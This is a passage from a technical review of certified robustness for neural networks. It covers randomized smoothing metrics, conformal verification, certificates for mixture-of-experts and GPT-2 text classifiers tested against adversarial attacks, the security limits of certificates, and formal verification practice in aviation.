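Sun and colleagues' main tables contain no attack results for the smoothed classifiers, so they don't show how much of the uncertified share is vulnerable. The formula gives the largest radius that can be guaranteed from p alone. But real networks rarely have a perfectly flat boundary in the worst direction, so the smoothed classifier g may be robust well beyond the certified radius R.

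### The dispute over average certified radius

Researchers often summarize smoothing results with the average certified radius (ACR), which counts the radius as zero for any image that is not correctly classified. The ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

Sun and colleagues argue that the field should abandon this measure, because a classifier can raise it by improving only on images that are already easy. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ. Raising p from zero to 0.76 adds the same amount to the average, even though it turns an image the network always gets wrong into one it usually gets right.

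In an extreme case, a classifier that ignores its input can have a high ACR. Consider a dataset with two equally common classes and σ = 1. One classifier always gives the same answer, so it is right on half the images and never changes its mind. Another is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image. Sun and colleagues calculated both averages:

| Noisy copies per image | ACR, constant answer | ACR, 90% right on every image |
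|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking by average certified radius (ACR) changes twice as the number of copies grows, and the constant classifier stays ahead beyond 200 copies. Its ACR has no upper limit, while the other classifier's approaches 1.28. Yet with 200 copies, the constant classifier's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 50%, and the other's is nearly 100%.

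Trained networks show a milder form of the problem. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, ordinary training on noisy images gave an ACR of 0.562, and CAT-RS, a more elaborate method, gave 0.757. But CAT-RS was less accurate at radius zero (62.3% compared with 68.7%). Measured by gradient size, images with p above one half had, on average, 4.28 times as much influence as harder images in CAT-RS training, compared with 0.45 times as much in ordinary noise training.

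Sun and colleagues then tried to raise the ACR deliberately. Partway through training, they discarded the images with low p, sampled the remaining easy ones more often, and used an attack to find more difficult noise. This gave the highest ACR in their CIFAR-10 comparison at every σ, including 0.760 at σ = 0.5. On ImageNet, it achieved 85% to 97% of the best earlier methods' gain over ordinary noise training.

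Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the field has made real progress at large radii. At radius 1.5 with σ = 0.5, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 9.4% after ordinary noise training, 27.1% with CAT-RS and 29.0% with the deliberately biased method. A user who mainly fears large changes to the input might reasonably accept lower accuracy at small ones, but Sun and colleagues object that one average hides this choice. Of ten papers they surveyed that customized the network and claimed the best results, seven based the claim on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

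They recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, or the whole distribution of p over the test images. For a given σ, if one classifier has at least as many images as another above every value of p from 0.5 to 1, it is at least as good at every radius, whatever the sample size.

### Conformal verification

NNV and its successor n2v, two of the tools in the 2026 competition, also offer a method based on conformal prediction. In the report by Ladner and colleagues, NNV's developers explain that this method handles large networks and inputs better than their other methods but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

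Conformal prediction uses the ranking of random samples to bound a network's behavior on the next sample. Suppose a verifier draws 999 random points from the perturbation set, records the network's margin at each one, and then draws one more point in the same way. All 1,000 points are equally likely to have the lowest margin, so the chance that the new point's margin is below all the others is at most 1 in 1,000. If the lowest recorded margin is 0.12, the verifier can report that the next random point will have a margin of at least 0.12, using a procedure that is right at least 99.9% of the time. The same reasoning can give a region that contains the network's next output with a chosen probability, and the verifier can check whether that region satisfies the property.

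This guarantee covers a new point drawn from the same distribution, not every point in the set, and an attacker does not choose points at random. In SoundnessBench, random points almost never land close to the planted counterexamples, so a conformal guarantee could be valid for an input that is known to be vulnerable. Random testing would have been misleading for Dikmen's speech classifier for the same reason.

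Smoothing also samples at random, but it gives a guarantee for every point within the radius because the smoothed classifier g averages over the noise, which limits how quickly its vote can change as the image changes. Conformal verification doesn't alter the network, so any rare failures remain. Its results are sampling estimates of how the network behaves on random changes, and they should not count towards certified accuracy. The competition's scoring has no separate category for them.

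### Word changes in language models

Text has a finite number of variants, but too many to check. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), which allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a sound verifier that can only query the model would, in the worst case, have to try every permitted input.

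Researchers therefore certify much narrower claims, such as that a model's classification of a text stays the same when an attacker changes a few words. Smoothing suits this task because it can hide random words instead of adding noise. RanMASK masks words at random, classifies each masked copy and takes a vote. SelfDenoise uses a language model to fill the gaps before classifying the copies. *CluCERT* (2025) adapts smoothing to synonym substitution.

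*CertMoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested such certificates on three mixture-of-experts models with 14 to 42 billion parameters. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The models classified 100 sentences as positive or negative (SST-2) and 100 news items by topic (AGNews). A text counted as certified if the method guaranteed its label against at least one changed word. The study then used three standard attacks to try to change the smoothed model's answer within each certified radius, so the certificates and the attacks apply to the same classifier.

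| Model and task | Certified by RanMASK | Of these, broken | Certified with CertMoE | Of these, broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE, SST-2 | 94% | 33% | 64% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, SST-2 | 89% | 39% | 44% | 9% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE, SST-2 | 94% | 36% | 38% | 0% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, AGNews | 89% | 10% | 78% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, AGNews | 72% | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE, AGNews | 89% | 8% | 27% | 0% |

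The certificates were supposed to hold with 90% confidence, so sampling error cannot explain failure rates above 30%. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to routing. In two of the models, masking words changed the selected experts for more than half of the tokens, and the researchers argue that existing methods wrongly assume a fixed network.

That explanation is doubtful. Smoothing requires no assumptions about the network's internals, and a model whose input determines which experts run is still a fixed function of that input.

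The low masking rate may be another cause. The experiments hid only 20% of the words, so a changed word stays visible in about 80% of the masked copies. If the model changed its answer on all of those copies, the vote would flip, so even a unanimous vote on the original text cannot rule out a successful attack.

The certificates must rely on something more, which in CertMoE is a constant γ. With Δ as the probability that a changed word stays visible, the condition for a certificate is

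(vote share of the top class) − (vote share of the runner-up) > 2γΔ

The constant γ is how often the model chooses a given class when a changed word is visible. It depends partly on the attacker's text, which is unknown in advance, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from samples. In the worst case γ is 1, and the lead would have to exceed 1.6, but two shares that add up to at most 1 can't differ by more than 1. Without a proven limit on γ, these certificates are estimates, although the papers present them as guarantees. Running the same test on models without experts would show whether routing matters.

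CertMoE adds a check on the experts. It estimates how often each expert is active on masked copies of a text and certifies that changed versions will use only experts from a selected pool. It then restricts the model to that pool, certifies the vote, and uses the smaller of the two certified radii. Requiring changed texts to use exactly the same experts as the original left no certificates in one test on SST-2.

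The check greatly reduced both the number of certificates issued and the number that attacks broke. For Phi-3.5-MoE on SST-2, attacks broke 34 of RanMASK's 94 certificates and none of CertMoE's 38. With no failures among 38, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 8% (at 95% confidence), and stronger attacks might find more failures. CertMoE helped less when combined with SelfDenoise. On AGNews with Qwen1.5-MoE, attacks broke 17% of the combined method's 81 certificates, compared with 18% of the 84 issued by SelfDenoise alone.

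### Regions around word embeddings

Formal methods need a continuous region, so they usually work with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) and *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) both use zonotopes to enclose every layer's possible outputs. A zonotope contains every point reached by starting at a centre and adding fixed vectors, each multiplied by any number from −1 to 1. The resulting certificates are formal, but the method is incomplete, meaning it can fail to certify inputs that are robust.

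*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to BERT-tiny, a text classifier with 4.4 million parameters, and GPT-2, which has 124 million. The competition's sentence classifier has about 4,000. In the perturbation set, every coordinate of every token's embedding can move by up to ε. The certified claim is that BERT-tiny's label, or GPT-2's most likely next token, stays the same.

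| Model | ε | Certified | Survived attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, 100 texts | 0.0005 | 98% | 99% |
| BERT-tiny, 100 texts | 0.001 | 97% | 98% |
| BERT-tiny, 100 texts | 0.002 | 95% | 98% |
| GPT-2, 50 texts | 0.0005 | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-2, 50 texts | 0.001 | 92% | 96% |
| GPT-2, 50 texts | 0.002 | 40% | 90% |

Zhang and colleagues calculate that certified radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so these certificates do not cover replacing even one word.

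The certificates in the table are also not fully formal, although the paper calls them sound. The method approximates the whole model by a linear function near the original input and must bound the error of that approximation. It estimates the error from a sample of altered inputs and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor, which is 2 for GPT-2. Earlier drafts used a factor of 1.5, and PGD attacks found counterexamples to two of the resulting certificates. Raising the factor to 2 removed those failures and lowered the certified share at the largest radius from 54% to 40%. Attacks then found no counterexample to any certificate in the table, but choosing a factor to fit known failures does not prove that the error bound holds, and the paper states no confidence level for it.

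On a small four-layer test model, the sampled estimate was at most 1.33% of the proven error bound. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the estimate is safe, but only the proven bound is guaranteed to hold. Using that bound instead would make the error term at least 75 times larger on the small model and would probably eliminate most certificates on GPT-2.

Some of their results for GPT-2's first layer are fully analytical. They concern attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs other tokens when processing a given one, and certify that the token with the most weight stays the same. At ε = 0.001, the method certified 70.2% of cases, and 72.7% survived attack. The formal guarantee therefore covers almost all the cases that survived attack, but it applies to one step inside the model rather than to its output.

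## What a certificate says about security in use

Researchers measure certified accuracy on labelled inputs that they know are unaltered. A system in use receives unlabelled inputs, some of which an attacker may already have altered. In their position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates therefore offer much less security than the word "guarantee" suggests, and may even do harm.

### Stable answers and correct answers

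A certificate guarantees that the network's answer stays the same within a certain distance of an input, but that answer may be wrong. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a smoothed classifier that returns the same class for every input with a constant probability of 0.75. Every input receives a certificate, including those the classifier gets wrong.

This objection does not apply to certified accuracy, which counts an input only if the answer matches the label. On a test set with ten equally common classes, the constant classifier would have a certification rate of 100% but a certified accuracy of 10%. The problem arises in use, when the system has a certificate but no label to check the answer against.

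The competition's CNN-7 at radius 2/255 illustrates how large the problem could be. The verifier certified 6,604 images that the network classified correctly, and the network misclassified another 1,646. The counts do not show how many of those wrong answers are stable. A certified answer on an unaltered image could therefore be right anywhere from 80% of the time, if all of them are stable, to 100%, if none are. A developer could find out by running the verifier on the misclassified test images.

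An altered input can also carry a certificate. The one-input network with margin 1.5 − |x| changes its answer at x = 1.5. If an attacker moves an input from 0 to 3, a verifier can certify the wrong answer at any radius below 1.5, just as it could certify the right answer at 0. If the attacker moves the input only to 1.6, the certifiable radius shrinks to 0.1. A small radius may therefore be a warning sign, but an unaltered input at 1.4 has the same small radius. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate cannot show whether somebody has tampered with an input. In their view, a system can reliably act only on the absence of a certificate.

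That claim is too strong if the attacker's changes have a known limit. Suppose a system receives an input z and certifies its answer at radius ε. If the attacker changed the original by at most ε, the original is within the certified region around z, so the network would have given it the same answer and the attack did not affect the result. The move from 0 to 3 worked only because it was longer than any radius a verifier could certify at 3. Cullen and colleagues accept that the answer stays constant against attackers who cannot exceed the certified distance. But the certificate is not evidence that attackers will stay within that distance. That evidence has to come from knowledge of the system, such as who can reach a sensor and how much they could alter its signal.

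Certificates may also help an attacker, because anyone who can see a certified radius knows that the region inside it contains no counterexample. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access. Disclosing a certificate does not make it false or create new counterexamples, though. Anyone with the network's weights could run a verifier themselves, so secrecy matters mostly when outsiders can only query the system.

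More broadly, the position paper warns of "security theater", in which organizations that trust a certificate neglect their other defences. It accepts that a partial guarantee still improves security, but says complacency is likely to outweigh the benefit. The paper does not study how people respond to certificates, so this remains a plausible concern rather than a finding.

### Changes outside the perturbation set

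A certificate for one kind of change may cover very little of another. Cullen and colleagues show how to convert a certified radius from one measure of distance to another. On a CIFAR-10 image, a Euclidean certificate at radius 0.5 covers a change of just over two brightness steps in every value at once. A per-pixel certificate at 8/255 covers every change up to a Euclidean distance of only 8/255, or 0.031, because an attacker could put the whole change into one value. Changing a single value by nine steps takes the image outside the certified set, even though it looks almost the same.

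Cullen and colleagues add that certificates of this kind are unlikely to cover rotations or shifts of the image. They point out that a radius means little unless we know how far apart the inputs in a dataset are. For example, a Euclidean radius of 2 around one input might include every other input in one dataset and none in another.

### A check that every network passes

Certificates can also mislead when the certified property differs from the failure that users fear. In *When Certificates Fail*, Bindra (2026) studied decoders for neural interfaces, which infer what a person intends from recordings of brain activity. Sensors on the scalp recorded electrical activity from nine people as they imagined making one of four movements. The decoders included EEGNet, a neural network with 2,484 parameters, and two older decoders, CSP+LDA and FBCSP+LDA, which combine signal filters with a linear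 classifier. Bindra trained the decoders on one session from each person and tested them on another session.

Bindra calculated a Lipschitz constant L for EEGNet by multiplying bounds for its layers. The network passed an output-sensitivity check if an input change of size ε moved its outputs by no more than Lε. EEGNet passed for all nine people at every budget ε. Bindra then attacked all three decoders using PGD with 40 steps and two restarts. The table shows their average accuracy. Random guessing would give 25%.

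| Budget ε | EEGNet | CSP+LDA | FBCSP+LDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 59.4% | 58.6% | 61.7% |
| 0.05 | 53.7% | 52.1% | 56.4% |
| 0.10 | 48.5% | 45.3% | 52.3% |
| 0.25 | 33.7% | 25.1% | 37.3% |
| 0.50 | 17.2% | 6.8% | 18.3% |
| 1.00 | 3.0% | 0.3% | 2.7% |

Passing the output-sensitivity check is no evidence of robustness. If L is a valid limit on the network's sensitivity, no change of size ε can move the outputs by more than Lε, so every network passes, even one with random weights. Suppose L is 40, ε is 0.25 and the correct class leads by 0.5. An attack that moves the outputs by 2 can reverse that lead, even though 2 is far below Lε, which is 10.

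Bindra also ran a margin test like Murray's, counting the inputs with a margin above √2·Lε. The factor √2 allows for one score falling while another rises. No input passed at any nonzero budget, so EEGNet's certified accuracy at ε = 0.25 was 0%. Its accuracy under attack at that budget was 33.7%. These are consistent lower and upper bounds on true robust accuracy, and no certificate of a correct answer failed.

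Bindra acknowledges that L is a loose bound and that tighter local bounds might certify some inputs. The paper's claim that the gap between certificates and attacks is independent of the decoder's architecture is too strong, because Bindra computed no certificates for the two older decoders. The results for those decoders show only that they are vulnerable too.

Ordinary faults also lowered EEGNet's accuracy, by 32 percentage points for strong noise in one frequency band and by 29 for the most severe loss of recording channels. Bindra added these faults after the signals were processed, so faults in a real device might have different effects. Even so, anyone relying on such a decoder would need evidence about noise and lost channels as well as attacks.

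### Regions that contain few real sentences

In safeNLP, the competition's benchmark of sentence classifiers, the perturbation sets are boxes around sentence embeddings. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) examines how well such regions represent language and calls the mismatch the "embedding gap". One of its examples is a chatbot that must recognize when a user asks whether it is human, because proposed laws would require a truthful answer. A verifier can prove that the chatbot's classifier recognizes every vector in a box as that question.

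Most vectors in the box do not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may be a vector that no user could produce by typing. A certificate may also cover few real sentences, and a paraphrase of the original may have an embedding outside the box. Casadio and colleagues found that when regions were defined only by distance, smaller regions were easier to verify but covered fewer unseen sentences. A higher verification rate can therefore come from less useful certificates.

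They solve this by building each region from variations of a sentence. They change characters, words or the whole phrasing, embed the results and enclose them in a box, which they can rotate for a closer fit. Suppose two versions of a sentence have embeddings at (0, 0) and (1, 1). An upright box around them must include the corners (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are far from both versions, but a narrow box along the diagonal leaves those corners out. The regions built from variations were easier to verify and also covered more unseen sentences. Both their size and their shape contributed to the improvement.

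A region can also include a sentence with a different meaning. A language model rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which drops the question of whether the chatbot is human. If the new sentence's embedding falls inside a verified region, the certificate guarantees the wrong answer. Casadio and colleagues recommend reporting these embedding errors alongside the verification rate.

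An attack that edits the text directly produces counterexamples that a user could type, but someone still has to check that the edits have not changed the meaning.

### How aviation combines proofs and tests

In aviation, engineers use formal proofs to cover situations that tests cannot reach, since simulations can cover only a finite number of encounters. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian (2019) used verifiers to bound a network's outputs, then calculated every way an encounter could unfold if the aircraft's movements stayed within certain limits. This proved that some of the networks were safe under those limits. Relaxing the limits allowed potentially unsafe encounters, so the guarantee holds only if the limits are realistic. But the proof covers the encounter between the aircraft, which is much more closely tied to the risk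 of collision than the stability of a single output is.

In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published ForMuLA, a report on formal methods for machine learning. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes the report's test case, a network that estimates the remaining useful life of an aircraft's mechanical bearings. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground. The project combined formal and statistical methods to assess the data and check the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. EASA notes that the formal tools need more development before they can handle large models.

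Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, notes that the same application appears in the verification competition. Cofer uses "stability" for what machine-learning researchers usually call robustness, which concerns small changes around training points. In Cofer's terms, "robustness" concerns inputs near the edge of the conditions the system was designed for, and "generalization" concerns new inputs within those conditions.

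Cofer lists verifiers as one tool among several, along with dense testing, monitors for unfamiliar inputs and a backup system that can take over during flight. One project used the verifier Marabou to examine a Boeing collision-avoidance network. Marabou confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another flying dangerously close in the same direction. It also showed that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. Cofer thought small networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs could qualify for even the most critical functions, but that complex ones, such as vision systems, could not yet.

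Airbus has tested a similar combination of attacks and proofs. In *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024) studied prototype networks that predict 81 stresses in an aircraft's structure from 216 loads. If each load changed by up to 5%, each predicted stress had to stay within 5% of its original value, or within 1 unit if that value was small. They ran PGD on 1,000 test points, then CROWN on the points where PGD found no violation, and finally an exact solver on any still undecided.

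| Training | Violations found by PGD | Certified by CROWN | Certified by exact solver | Total time | Exact solver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes through the data | 442 | 554 | 4 | 16.6 s | 267 s |
| 500 passes through the data | 448 | 529 | 23 | 320 s | 1,091 s |

PGD found every violation, and all the other points were proved stable. But stability did not indicate how well a network had learned its task, because the property compares each prediction with the network's own original prediction, not with the true stress. The barely trained network was stable at 55.8% of the points and the one trained for longer at 55.2%, although Ducoffe and colleagues expect longer training to improve accuracy.

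Aviation rules for machine learning are still being developed. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a planned standard for developing and checking machine-learning systems, with publication then expected in June 2026. EUROCAE lists supporting information for the standard as a draft due in June 2027. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the specifications cover technical robustness, and a second proposal will link them to existing aviation rules.

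### From a test set to new inputs

A certificate for a test image covers only that image's perturbation set, and a new photograph will almost never fall inside it. The certification rate can carry over to new images as an estimate. If CNN-7's 10,000 test images are a random sample of the images it will receive, its certified accuracy of 66.04% has a 95% confidence interval of 65.1% to 67.0%. This interval estimates the share of new images that the network would classify correctly and the same verifier could certify with the same resources. True robust accuracy on new images is between about 65.1% and 73.5%, allowing for sampling error in both the certified accuracy and the attack accuracy.

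The uncertainty is larger with fewer test inputs. Ducoffe and colleagues' figure of 55.2% comes from 1,000 test inputs, so its margin of error is about three percentage points, even though they settled every input exactly.

Small test sets cannot support claims of very high reliability. Even if all 1,000 points had been stable, the true share of unstable points could have been as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 per million predictions, at 95% confidence. Ducoffe and colleagues acknowledge that proving stability at a finite set of points does not establish it across the whole range of inputs.

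Networks with a few inputs, each within known limits, may not need this kind of sampling. Clavière, of Collins Aerospace, describes a method that repeatedly divides the whole input space and uses formal verification to bound the network's error on new inputs. The bound is a mathematical guarantee, so it does not depend on a confidence level. The method is designed for low-dimensional inputs, so it is not suitable for photographs.

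The confidence intervals also assume that future inputs resemble the test set. A new camera or different lighting could change both the certification rate and the attack success rate by an unknown amount. EASA reports that its MLEAP research project studied data representativeness separately from robustness, and a developer likewise needs separate evidence for each. The developer can rerun the verifier and the attack on newly collected images, but measuring certified accuracy also requires labels.

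### Other perturbations and adaptive attackers

As with smaller and larger radii, a certificate still holds for any perturbation set inside the original one, and a counterexample still holds for any set that contains the original. If neither set contains the other, as can happen when the new set consists of rotations, the original certification rate gives no lower bound on robustness to the new changes, and the original attack success rate gives no upper bound.

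A sound certificate that allows for rounding holds within the perturbation set, even against an attack designed for that specific network. CNN-7's attack success rate of 13% is only a lower bound, which such an attack might exceed.

That 13% is also not the probability that a real attack will succeed. An attacker without access to the weights may miss counterexamples that PGD would find. But the same certified accuracy offers much less protection against an attacker who can choose which image to alter than against one who must use whichever image comes next. The verifier's run found counterexamples for 10.92% of all the test images, so if an attacker can choose from ten random images, the chance that at least one has a known counterexample is about 69%.
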